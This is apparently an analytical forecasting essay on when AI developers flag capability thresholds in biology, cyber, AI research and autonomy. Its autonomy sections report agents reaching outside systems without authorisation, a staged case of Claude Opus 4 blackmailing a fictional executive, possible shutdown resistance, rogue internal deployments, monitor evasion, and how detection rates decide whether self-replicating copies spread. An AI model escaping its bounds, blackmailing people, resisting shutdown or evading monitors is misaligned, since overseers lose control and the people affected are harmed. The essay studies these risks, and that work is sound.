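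A flag based on a forecast can also come before the capability, although flags usually come after it. Anthropic's biological flag in May 2025 was for a finished model, while its AI research flag was for models that may not have existed yet. The 537 days between the flags may therefore be shorter than the time between the two capabilities.

Even the top of METR's range, 3, is well short of the factor of 5 in OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement.

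### OpenAI a week later

In September, about ten weeks before the flag for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI claimed to have reached a lesser milestone, an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. The milestone was a corporate goal and had no formal status in the Preparedness Framework.

The progression is at least coherent, since the High threshold means the equivalent of a mid-career engineer for every researcher, which is well above an intern. OpenAI next aims to have, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment.

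OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement should be easier to reach than Anthropic's threshold. One extra engineer per researcher would at most double or triple a team's labour, and Cotra's calculation suggests that doubling the pace of progress takes far more than that. If the two companies were about equally advanced, OpenAI should have flagged first, probably by several months, but it flagged a week after Anthropic. The public record doesn't show why. OpenAI may have been behind in using AI for its own research or slower to acknowledge that it had reached the threshold, or Anthropic may have flagged earlier because it relied on expectations.

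Google DeepMind does not appear to have announced that any of its models reached either of its two research levels, so it contributes no date.

### Scoring the projections

The table compares each projection with the flag it was about. A positive number means that the flag came later than projected.

| Projection | Projected date | Flag | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, one more gap of 203 days after cyber | 27 August 2026 | 17 November 2026 | +82 days |
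| OpenAI, doubled gap because the domains run in parallel | 18 March 2027 | 17 November 2026 | −121 days |
| OpenAI, Metaculus median from November 2025 | 16 December 2028 | 17 November 2026 | −760 days |
| Anthropic, two gaps after biology | 2 July 2026 | 10 November 2026 | +131 days |
| Anthropic, one gap after biology | 11 December 2025 | 10 November 2026 | +334 days |

For OpenAI, the naive rule did far better than the forecasters on Metaculus, who were off by more than two years, but the second row is worth checking before adopting it. The rule that treats the three domains as a sequence predicted a gap of 203 days, and the rule that treats them as parallel predicted 406. The actual gap was 285 days, which differs from each prediction by a factor of 1.4, so the result gives no reason to prefer either rule.

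A second gap of about 285 days, after a first of 203, slightly supports the idea that gaps between flags are regular. This result is 2.8 times as probable if gaps vary by only a fifth of their average as it is if flags arrive at random at a constant rate. Someone who had thought the two patterns equally likely would now put the regular one at about 74%. But most of the reasons for expecting these particular gaps to differ still apply.

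A forecaster who kept updating the random model would have done worse as time passed. In February, the model gave a 62% chance of a flag by the end of the year. By 9 July, after five months without a flag, it gave only a 27% chance of one by 17 November. The lack of flags lowered the forecast but turned out to be uninformative, or at least misleading.

The score of the OpenAI projection depends heavily on whether the first Astra or its successor was the first model to qualify as High in self-improvement. OpenAI seems not to have given the first Astra that rating when it launched the model on 3 September. If it had, the gap would have been 210 days, the error would have been a week, and the equal-gap rule would have looked very reliable.

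For Anthropic, the date projected by adding two gaps of 203 days was off by more than four months. The random model came closer. Its median for the sum of two gaps is 490 days rather than 406, which gives 24 September 2026, an error of 47 days. This is only weak evidence for the model, because its 90% range ran from two months to 21 years.

Anthropic took 537 days to go from its biological flag to its AI research flag, and OpenAI took a similar 488. The intervals are similar because the two companies raised their biological flags 56 days apart and their research flags seven days apart, so the intervals are closer to one observation than to two independent ones.

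### The match in July

The two-gap projection for Anthropic was 2 July 2026. METR thinks Anthropic's models may have crossed the threshold by 15 July 2026. Measured against that date, the projection's error is 13 days instead of 131.

A defender of the projection could argue that 15 July is the right date to use, because a projection should predict when a capability arrives. On that view, the 118 days from then to the determination were a delay for measurement, caution and paperwork. Anthropic has admitted that it recognized an earlier acceleration late, and METR found that its public report in August understated this one.

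However, 15 July is the cut-off date of the August risk report. METR was reviewing a description of the models as they stood on that day, so it gave its opinion as of that date. It found it plausible that the threshold "had been crossed by 15 July", which also allows for any earlier date, such as a day in May. None of METR's measurements point to mid-July in particular. If Anthropic had published its report six weeks later, with the same 30 days between coverage and publication, METR's date would have been in late August and there would have been no match.

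The match also requires accepting a view that only a minority of the researchers involved in METR's own assessment lean towards. And it mixes two measures, because it adds the 203-day gap between public announcements to the date of another public announcement, then compares the result with the date of a private crossing. A fair comparison would also need the dates when Anthropic's and OpenAI's models acquired the biological and cyber capabilities, which nobody knows.

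The near match is weak support for the rule, because choosing the date afterwards makes one easy to find. Five dates in 2026 could count as the moment Anthropic reached its threshold: 15 July, the August report, the 2 November filing, METR's assessment and the 10 November determination. The nearest to 2 July is 15 July, 13 days later, and 89 days of the year fall within 13 days of at least one of the five. A date drawn at random from 2026 would therefore have about a 24% chance of matching as closely as 2 July does. Allowing one gap or three instead of two would raise that chance further.

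### What informed people expected

Some researchers also had expectations that weren't based on gaps. METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, while METR's range starts at 1.3. According to Rodriguez, Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong and that the report makes superintelligence within one to two years seem much more likely. Thezvi was more surprised by these reactions than by the result, since the companies had been saying much the same about themselves for months.

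Greenblatt's concession is some evidence that METR is right, because he had stated a number that could turn out to be wrong, but it isn't proof. If Ord's 1.4 is correct and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, AI's contribution is about 1.3, and Greenblatt's forecast was fine.

The *AI 2027* scenario placed a doubling of research speed in early 2027. If METR is right, that was a few months too late, even though the scenario was much too optimistic about time horizons. The most likely explanation is that AI can speed up a company's research at far shorter time horizons than *AI 2027* assumed.

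The projection from time horizons put a working-year horizon, about 2,000 hours, in July 2028, 20 months after Anthropic's determination. A working year was a guess at the horizon models would need to replace researchers. Anthropic instead met its threshold through the acceleration of research, when the best public models had horizons of roughly 40 hours. For OpenAI, going from GPT-5.3-Codex's 6.5 hours to 40 takes about 2.6 doublings, a little more than the 0.9 to 2.3 between its biological and cyber flags. The equal-gap rule had implied a self-improvement threshold of 12 to 32 hours, which was too low but much closer to 40 than 2,000 was.

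Forecasts for the substitution route, which is still unresolved, differ enough to be worth scoring later. In a post that thezvi quotes, Todd extrapolates Anthropic's automation data and projects that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The projection from the horizon line is at least half a year later.

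## Can an autonomy threshold be dated in the same way?

A date can be projected only for a defined event. AI research had two such events, because OpenAI and Anthropic had each written down a threshold and each announced that it had been met. Neither company has one for autonomy, meaning a model's ability to operate or copy itself for long periods without human help. Both once had a threshold for self-replication but have since removed it.

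### What OpenAI used to track

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had a category called model autonomy, with four levels:

| Level | What the model could do |
|---|---|
| Low | Take single actions when told to |
| Medium | Chain varied actions together and acquire resources, for example by renting a cloud server or completing a paid freelance job; or do well-specified coding tasks in a toy repository |
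| High | Do open-ended, novel machine-learning work in a production codebase that would be a significant step towards self-improvement |
| Critical | Survive and replicate at a profit outside the developer's control with minimal instruction; or copy itself out past the security then in place; or do AI research entirely on its own |

These levels measure different abilities. Medium includes acquiring resources, High covers only research, and a model could reach Critical through research alone. The public therefore couldn't have learned from a High flag for autonomy whether a model could survive by itself.

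OpenAI would probably have had to raise that flag by November 2026, when it found that GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold for self-improvement. A model that helps every researcher as much as a mid-career engineer would can presumably do open-ended work in a production codebase. But the flag would then have marked the same capability as the AI research flag.

The second route to Critical has a different problem because it depends on the developer's security as well as on the model. If OpenAI improved its security, a model that had met the threshold could fall back below it without changing.

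In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi was glad the framework existed but thought the High threshold for autonomy, and the Critical thresholds in general, were too high. OpenAI gave its first Medium rating for autonomy in January 2025 and dropped the category three months later.

### Two research categories

When OpenAI broke up model autonomy in April 2025, it kept self-improvement as a tracked category because it saw a distinct danger there, a rapid acceleration in capabilities that would be hard to follow and perhaps impossible to undo. It moved the rest into two research categories, on the grounds that it didn't yet understand the routes to severe harm well enough:

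- **Long-range autonomy** is the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions without human direction, sufficient to cause the kind of harm a High threshold describes, such as a cyberattack.
- **Autonomous replication and adaptation** is the ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm, without using capabilities that OpenAI tracks elsewhere.

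The final condition would exclude a model that broke into a data centre to run copies of itself, because OpenAI would count that as a cyber capability. Only a model that supported itself in some other way, such as through paid work or fraud, would clearly belong in the replication category.

OpenAI sets no levels for replication or long-range autonomy, so no model can reach High in either. Its listed response to replication is to make it a tracked category. The company would have to amend its policy, write a threshold and test a model against it before it could flag the model. The 203 days between its biological and cyber flags included no such step. For long-range autonomy, the response is a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model is already High or Critical in a tracked category, and OpenAI doesn't have to announce when a model became autonomous.

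OpenAI has promised to publish results for its three tracked categories (biology, cyber and self-improvement) in major releases, but only summaries, where feasible, for its research categories. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card accordingly opens with a verdict on each tracked category.

The LessWrong post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* strongly objected to the change, arguing that autonomy was emerging rapidly and that results from RepliBench, a self-replication benchmark published the same week, showed models getting close. OpenAI had a reasonable case for treating replication differently, since a copy of a model on a rented server doesn't by itself hurt anybody. But the same is true of self-improvement, which OpenAI tracks because of what could follow. The events of 2026 make the objection look stronger.

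### What is in force now

OpenAI's closest equivalent to an autonomy threshold is in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on its legal obligations. The framework sets three tiers for loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. At Tier 3, a model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, operates autonomously for extended periods and is stealthy enough that monitoring can't rule out that it is evading control. One of OpenAI's examples is a model acquiring resources and expanding "against active countermeasures".

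A model would need all of these abilities to fit the description, so one that could keep itself running for a year but was only a mediocre scientist would not qualify. OpenAI also calls the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement, and says they may change substantially. Tier 3 would be difficult to date even with full access to the models.

Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023. It has since replaced its early threshold for autonomous replication with thresholds for AI research. In version 3.4, Anthropic deals with autonomy mainly through the threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. This threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. It applies only if these traits together make it plausible that the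 systems could carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a global catastrophe.

Two of those three conditions are about how a company uses its models. Anthropic could meet this threshold by giving an existing model more access, or avoid it by restricting a more capable one, so a trend in capability can't be used to predict when that will happen. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) places misalignment under the heading "Autonomy threat model 1" and argues through eight claims, rather than a simple pass-or-fail test, that the risk is acceptable. The first claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the report lists among its limitations that this could be wrong.

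Google DeepMind's nearest equivalent is a pair of levels for instrumental reasoning, which concern whether a model understands its situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, to undermine human control. A model might do that while running entirely on Google's own computers, so reaching these levels wouldn't show that it could survive independently either.

### Working for a long time

"Autonomy" can mean working on a long task, acquiring and holding resources, or staying active when people try to shut a model down. A model can be good at one of these and bad at the others.

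The first has the best data, which comes from METR's time horizons. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is about one work week at 50% success. But in METR's tests, somebody supplies the task, the computer and the electricity, so the results show that a model can work competently without supervision, but not that it could set up an operation of its own.

### Acquiring and holding resources

The best public measurement here comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models in controlled environments on the abilities they would need to replicate themselves. Success rates rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

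Those figures are enough for a projection. A 5% success rate is odds of 1 to 19, and 60% is odds of 3 to 2, so the odds rose about 28-fold, or by a factor of 5.3 per year. Reaching 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, takes another factor of six, so at the same pace it would happen about 13 months after the 60% result.

That date would not mark an autonomy threshold, because nobody has decided which score counts as dangerous. An average over separate tasks can also overstate a model's ability to complete the whole process. Suppose replicating takes four steps and a model succeeds at each 60% of the time, independently. It would complete all four only 13% of the time, and would need a success rate of about 84% on each step to complete them half the time.

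Keeping resources is harder to test than obtaining them, because it depends on how hard people try to take them back. Suppose defenders find and shut down 5% of running copies each day. A copy then lasts 20 days on average, and the number of copies grows only if each starts more than one other in that time. A model that needs 30 days to start a new copy will die out. If defenders find only 2% a day, a copy lasts 50 days on average and the same model spreads.

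Whether a model can "survive and replicate" therefore depends on who is looking for it. Looking also takes a lot of computing. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, even though it covers agents on OpenAI's own systems, where the company knows where to look. No developer or institute appears to have published a measurement of how long a model could support itself while people tried to stop it.

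### Resisting shutdown

Much of the public evidence on shutdown concerns whether models would resist it, rather than whether they could. Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*, a rather mocking news article, reports that researchers in June 2025 found a case of Claude Opus 4 blackmailing a fictional executive, and that Anthropic warned investors in a leaked prospectus that its models could develop self-preserving behaviour and resist shutdown. The blackmail took place in a staged scenario, and the warning is a risk disclosure, which companies write broadly for legal reasons. Neither is evidence of how long a model could resist shutdown.

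METR's Frontier Risk Report comes closer. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge.

This is the strongest outside judgement on the subject, but its qualifications matter. "Plausibly" is close to the standard for a precautionary flag, because it means METR couldn't rule the ability out. "Start" and "minimal" set a low bar, well below surviving for months. A rogue deployment inside an AI company would also use the company's own computers, so the agents would need to hide but not to earn money or rent servers.

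METR's conclusion and Anthropic's August claim about covert capabilities can both be true if a small hidden deployment takes less skill at concealment than lasting sabotage does. Better tests of concealment would help settle whether it does. METR has a prototype test that measures how well monitors catch agents working on side tasks and how well agents evade them, but its results so far are preliminary.

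### Agents that reached outside systems

In 2026, agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside systems without authorisation during tests or training. Besides the breach of Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent gained access to a public chatbot service while working on a training task, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July in which Claude models reached the internet and accessed real companies' systems, according to Protos.

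These incidents are better evidence than benchmark scores in one respect, because the networks were real and nobody had designed them to be solvable. They show that agents could complete enough steps in a row to get beyond the boundaries their developers intended, without anyone asking them to.

They are much weaker evidence of independence, because the agents were running on their developers' computers and had not obtained their own. How far an agent gets also depends on how strong the barrier is. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its incidents were best understood as a consequence of misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists that letter among the criticisms of the company and notes that Anthropic later walked it back. For a capability threshold, the dispute about goals matters less than the misconfiguration, because an agent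 that gets through a misconfigured barrier has shown less ability than one that defeats a properly configured one.

The consequences were still as serious as those of a flag. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models for safety and security work (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026), and TechCrunch connected the pause to the incidents. The Preparedness Framework requires such a halt only at the Critical level. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, though InfoCom reports that the company said the decision was unrelated to any security incident.

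### Choosing a date anyway

Someone who wanted an autonomy date could pick one of these events. The table counts from OpenAI's cyber flag on 5 February 2026.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days after the cyber flag |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered by METR's Frontier Risk Report | February to March | Up to 54 |
| METR publishes the report | 19 May | 103 |
| Anthropic discloses three incidents | 30 July | 175 |
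| METR publishes its investigation of the Hugging Face incident | 26 August | 202 |
| OpenAI pauses training and testing | September | 208 to 237 |

The equal-gap rule predicted 203 days, and METR published its findings one day before the projected date. This is the closest match between the rule and any event, but it is worthless as evidence because no model became more autonomous that day. The date in the table is only when METR published, more than a month after the breach.

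The lack of an autonomy flag is equally uninformative. OpenAI has had no autonomy threshold since April 2025, so it would not have raised a flag however autonomous its models were.

### Gradual arrival, or not yet?

One reading of this record is that autonomy has already arrived, but gradually, so it has no single date, and that developers did not flag it because they had removed the threshold. Agents complete week-long tasks, pass most of the tests for self-replication, and have escaped their developers' test environments often enough that a leading company stopped work.

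The other is that there is no public evidence of a model paying for its own computing, keeping copies running for weeks and surviving attempts to remove it. OpenAI's 2023 threshold required roughly that combination, and a model that can do each part in tests may still fail to do them all together.

The second reading fits the evidence better if the question is about survival and replication, which an autonomy threshold was meant to catch. But the absence of sustained operation is weaker evidence than it looks, because developers stop agents when they notice them. If models had the ability and developers still caught them early in 90% of incidents, there would be a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of seeing no sustained operation in the five incidents above. Seeing none should therefore reduce the odds that models have the ability by only about 40%.

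A trial on the open internet would be reckless, so better evidence has to come from a closed network with people playing the defenders. A developer could define the threshold as, for example, a model keeping a copy of itself running on that network for 30 days against a team of a stated size. Forecasters would then have a specific event to predict, though its date would still depend on how strong the team was.

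OpenAI seems to be moving in another direction. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose shared industry standards that would limit how far AI can surpass people. A News reports that the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. To say when it applies, OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. (A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better.)

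Perplexity is a continuous measure, so forecasters could extrapolate it as they do time horizons. However, InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own models' values, but they come from internal code and outsiders can't verify them.

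## Do the gaps shrink or grow as general capability rises?

Suppose every threshold sits at a fixed level of general capability. The time between two flags is then the distance between the levels divided by the speed at which the developer's models improve:

**gap = (L₂ − L₁) ÷ v**

The gap in years is (L₂ − L₁)/v, where L₁ and L₂ are the two thresholds' levels on a capability index and v is the number of points the developer's best model gains in a year. Faster progress shortens the gap only if the distance to the next threshold doesn't grow in proportion. If models improve twice as fast but the next threshold is twice as far away, the gap stays the same.

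### OpenAI's flags on Epoch's index

The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Models without step-by-step reasoning gained 6 points a year.

The index has no score for ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI flagged in biology in July 2025, but it scores OpenAI's best models from just before and after. o3-pro, from June, scored 147.5, and GPT-5, from August, scored 150. GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model flagged High in cyber, scored 156.2. Astra, which met the Critical level, scored 167.

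The older Medium ratings can be placed on the same scale. o1-preview, rated Medium in biology, scored 135.8. Deep research, rated Medium in cyber, has no score, so the table uses the 142.7 scored by o1, OpenAI's best released model at the time. Deep research may well have been stronger than o1, in which case the table understates the distance between the two ratings.

| Interval at OpenAI | Distance in points | Days | Implied points per year |
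|---|---|---|---|
| Biology Medium to cyber Medium | 6.9 | 124 to 180 | 14 to 20 |
| Biology High to cyber High | 6.2 to 8.7 | 203 | 11 to 16 |
| Cyber High to cyber Critical | 10.8 | 208 | 19 |

The last two intervals lasted almost the same time, but general capability rose by between 25% and 75% more in the second than in the first. On these figures, the capability gaps between thresholds were growing, and faster progress offset that growth almost exactly.

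The scores aren't precise enough to show whether the gaps shrink or grow. GPT-5.3-Codex marks the end of one gap and the start of the next, and Epoch AI's 90% interval for its score runs from 153.7 to 159.7. If its true score were 158, both gaps would be about nine points.

Flags also come only with new models, so each threshold lies somewhere between the score of the flagged model and that of the best model before it. For High in cyber, this uncertainty hardly matters, because GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 155.1 two months earlier. But the best OpenAI model before Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 161.7, so the Critical threshold could be anywhere from just above 161.7 to 167. The distance from High to Critical is therefore 5.5 to 11.9 points, and the distance from biology to cyber is 5.1 to 8.7. Because these ranges overlap, the two distances may be equal.

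A firmer conclusion is that the step from High to Critical is larger in biology than in cyber. OpenAI's models went from about 150 to 167 without a Critical finding in biology, so the step there is at least 17 points, compared with at most 12 in cyber.

### What a faster rate would do

At 14 points a year, a distance of 7 points takes six months to cover. If Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, as METR estimates, the rate would rise to about 27 points a year. At that rate, 7 points would take 3.2 months and 11 points would take five months. If progress fell back to 6 points a year, 7 points would take 14 months.

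The 1.9 figure comes from Anthropic's own index. Epoch AI's index shows no clear change industry-wide. Its top score rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini (September 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025), and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). Splitting the period at GPT-5 Pro (October 2025), which is closer to METR's dividing line, gives 12.8 points a year before and 18.2 after, a factor of 1.4. That increase is mostly because GPT-5 Pro was barely better than GPT-5.

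Anthropic's models do speed up on Epoch AI's index. They gained 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and 22.4 points a year from there to Fable 5, a factor of 1.7. In the second period, Anthropic went from 3 points behind OpenAI's best model to slightly ahead of it, which accounts for about a quarter of the gain. Without that quarter, the factor is 1.3. (Epoch AI's table doesn't include the unreleased Anthropic models that METR's figure depends on, so a real acceleration since the summer could be missing from it.)

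Forecasters had a similar disagreement over Mythos Preview in the spring. Todd noted that outside estimates put the model on trend on Epoch AI's index, while Anthropic's index showed about six months of progress in two months. He guessed that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics. A commenter replied that both charts used Anthropic's data, and that one converted it to compare Mythos with OpenAI's and Google's models. If the commenter is right, Mythos was a large advance over Anthropic's earlier models but on trend for the industry as a whole.

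OpenAI's best score rose by about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to Astra. At that rate, 7 points take a little over five months, so that is a better figure for OpenAI than 3.2 months.

### Can one index stand for every domain?

The formula assumes that biology, cyber and AI research all rise with the same index. Scores on different benchmarks do tend to rise together, and an index would make little sense if they didn't. But two abilities can be very highly correlated and still reach their thresholds in an unpredictable order. Take these invented scores:

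| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Cyber | 0 | 5 | 15 | 35 | 60 |

The correlation is 0.96. If both thresholds are set at 20, biology reaches its threshold 15 months before cyber, but if both are set at 50, cyber reaches its threshold five months before biology. OpenAI's record follows the same pattern, with biology first at High and cyber first at Critical.

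Real scores also suggest different speeds. On an index of this kind, a given gain in ability should multiply the odds of a correct answer by roughly the same factor on every test, provided the tests separate strong models from weak ones equally sharply. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, give the best scores at the start of 2025 and in October on three difficult tests:

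| Test | Early 2025 | October 2025 | Growth in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from over 100 fields) | 5% | 25% | 6.3 times |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 10% | 25% | 3 times |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level biology, chemistry and physics) | 75% | 85% | 1.9 times |

Some of the difference must come from the tests themselves. A score of 85%, for example, leaves little room to improve, especially if a few questions are faulty. Still, someone who followed only the science questions would have judged the pace of progress very differently from someone who followed the broad exam.

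On three of the four measures that Epoch AI examined in April 2026, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code for unusual machine-learning problems, without outside tools, and developers haven't focused their recent training on such work. The WeirdML data covers only about a year before reasoning models, so a change of pace could have gone unnoticed. But if the result is right, v depends on the domain, and developers partly choose it when they decide what to train on.

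The problem predates reasoning models. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that a forecaster in 2013 might have extrapolated speech recognition scores to 2015 quite well, but could not have known that reading comprehension would take off after 2016.

METR's evidence fits the formula better. Its 2025 comparison of time horizons across domains found that horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but were growing at a similar rate. This matches the formula, which describes a large gap between domains that improve at the same rate. A factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, which is a lag of 21 to 27 months if horizons double every four months. METR also scored its software tasks for "messiness", which includes mistakes that can't be undone and success that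 is hard to measure. Messy tasks were harder for models than for people, but models improved on them about as fast as on neat ones, as emptysqua.re notes in a review of METR's original paper.

### Cyber and biology on their own clocks

The UK AI Security Institute's cyber estimates provide the best separate trend for a flagged domain. The institute first estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. It later revised this to 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that trend too. Two doublings would take 16 months at the first rate and just over nine at the second. An acceleration that large would fit with OpenAI's short step from High to Critical in cyber, and there is no sign of a matching one in biology.

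The evidence from biology suggests the opposite. The virology and protocol tests that led developers to flag their models consist of written questions. A randomised laboratory trial published in early 2026 tested whether AI helped novices do the physical work and found no significant improvement. The trial used models from mid-2025, the same generation that three developers had flagged.

The trial found no significant improvement, but it may have been too small to detect a modest one. It also doesn't show that the developers were wrong to raise precautionary flags. But it does mean that 148 to 150 may be the level at which tests could no longer rule out danger, with the biological capability itself at a higher level. If that capability were at 155, cyber would be only 1.2 points above it, and the two capabilities would be about one month apart, even though the flags were almost seven months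 apart. If it were above 156, cyber would have come first.

The trial also shows how slow this kind of evidence is. By the time the results came out, OpenAI's best score on the index had risen by six to nine points, about the same as the gap between the biology and cyber flags. Experiments with people and cell cultures don't speed up when model progress does, so a developer that waits for them will flag biology at higher and higher index scores.

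### Why the gaps might shrink

The main reason is that one of the thresholds, AI research, affects when the others are reached. A model that speeds up AI research raises v, so every remaining threshold is reached sooner. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic made the general point in his response to METR, reproduced by ETV Bharat, that the speed of progress determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase.

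Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes Hyperdimensional in a personal capacity, distinguishes two kinds of this feedback. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input into making more and better versions of itself, as iron tools were for smelting iron. In strong recursion, it plans and develops its successor without people. He thinks METR's findings at Anthropic are good evidence of the weak kind and almost no evidence of the strong kind, because the measured gains are on well-specified tasks and people probably do most of the specifying.

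Weak recursion is enough to shrink the gaps. Ball expects it could bring faster progress over the coming year than we have seen so far and significantly raise the risk from the best systems in cryptography, biomedicine and chemical design. One of OpenAI's three categories covers biology and chemistry, and cryptography is relevant to another.

METR looked for limits that would stop this process at Anthropic and saw no evidence of major ones in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, Infobae reports. However, METR isn't confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible limits changed several times during the assessment. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

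The formula stops being useful if progress becomes extremely fast. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. If five years of progress took six months, v would rise tenfold, to 140 points a year, and models would cover a distance of 7 points in 18 days. Testing and deliberation alone can take longer than that, in which case the gap between two flags would depend more on the developer's review process than on its models.

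Long before that point, models could start to cross thresholds together because each new model is a bigger step up. OpenAI's records on Epoch AI's index since December 2025 are 155.1, 156.2, 158.6, 161.7 and 167, which are steps of 1.1, 2.3, 3.2 and 5.3 points. If two thresholds are 3 points apart and the steps are 5.3 points, the chance that a single model crosses both is 1 − 3 ÷ 5.3, or 43%, assuming the thresholds could lie anywhere relative to the steps. With steps of 2.3 points, no single model could cross both. When one model does cross both, the gap between the flags is zero, even though the thresholds are as far apart as before.

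### Why the gaps might grow

AI research needs more than code. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, which sounds like enough to multiply v several times over. A standard economic model gives a much smaller number:

1. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and the rest went on choosing questions, designing experiments and interpreting results. If both halves matter equally, research output is the square root of code multiplied by other work. Eight times the code with no help on the other half gives √8, or 2.8 times the output.
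2. Progress also depends on computing power for experiments, as in Cotra's calculation. Todd estimates that making researchers 1.6 times as productive speeds up overall progress about 1.2 times. Extending the same relationship, 2.8 times the output speeds up progress about 1.5 times.
3. AI-written code tends to be wordier, and staff write some of it only because it has become cheap. If the eightfold increase is worth only a fourfold one, research output doubles and progress speeds up 1.3 times.

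The second step is the least certain. If labour counts for a little over half of progress and computing power for the rest, the answer is 1.8 instead of 1.5. The first step could be an overestimate, though. If more code can't make up for a shortage of experiments and ideas at all, a researcher who no longer spends time on coding has twice as much time for everything else, so output can at most double. That limit wouldn't apply to AI that helped with choosing questions as well as with coding, and staff at Anthropic do report help beyond coding.

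Even under the pessimistic answer, v is higher than before. At 1.3 times 14 points a year, a distance of 7 points takes 4.6 months instead of six. Bottlenecks of this sort limit how far the gaps can shrink but don't make them grow, which would require slower progress or thresholds that are further apart.

A slowdown is possible. Ball observes that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in inference compute, the computing power that runs finished models. Anthropic's AI-assisted coding, experiment design and data generation all use inference compute, and every leading company has expanded it enormously since 2025. That expansion depends on how much capital the companies can raise, and some of the acceleration would stop if they couldn't raise enough. *METR Time Horizons* also forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, and a year of that period remains.

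The stronger argument is that future gaps could be longer than earlier ones simply because developers have already passed the nearer thresholds. Reinforcement learning suits cyber because an exploit either works or doesn't, while much of biology and the choice of research questions are harder to grade. OpenAI has already flagged the domains and levels that were easier to reach. The two that remain are Critical in biology, which is at least 17 points above High, and Critical in self-improvement, which requires full automation or a fivefold pace.

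### Delay by choice

Developers can also lengthen a gap on purpose. In its November statement on limits to superintelligence, OpenAI said its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Pausing evaluation can lengthen a gap even if training continues, because a developer can't flag a model it isn't testing. If the pause delayed GPT-6.2 Astra by its full length, then without it the 285 days between OpenAI's cyber and self-improvement flags would have been shorter by that amount.

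Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic wants the time to protect the model's weights better and improve alignment, and will wait longer if the work isn't good enough by January. The company has moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work and is moving over 100 more.

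A six-week delay would lose 1.6 points of progress at 14 points a year, or 3.1 at 27 points a year. The actual loss is probably smaller, because small-scale research continues during the delay and the eventual training run can use its findings. A delay lengthens a gap only if it falls between the two flags, because an earlier delay pushes back both dates equally.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that Anthropic sacrificed much. Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month, and nobody outside the company can check the original or the new date. Its products came out as usual, including Mythos 5.2 in November. Tech Trenches accepts that there probably was some delay, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, and that seems about right.

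The same post mentions a longer delay, from February to June 2026, when Anthropic held back Mythos. That delay worked differently because a company's own researchers can still use a finished model that hasn't been released, so capability can keep rising inside the company at nearly full speed. Holding back a finished model postpones product launches, and any flags that depend on them, without slowing v much.

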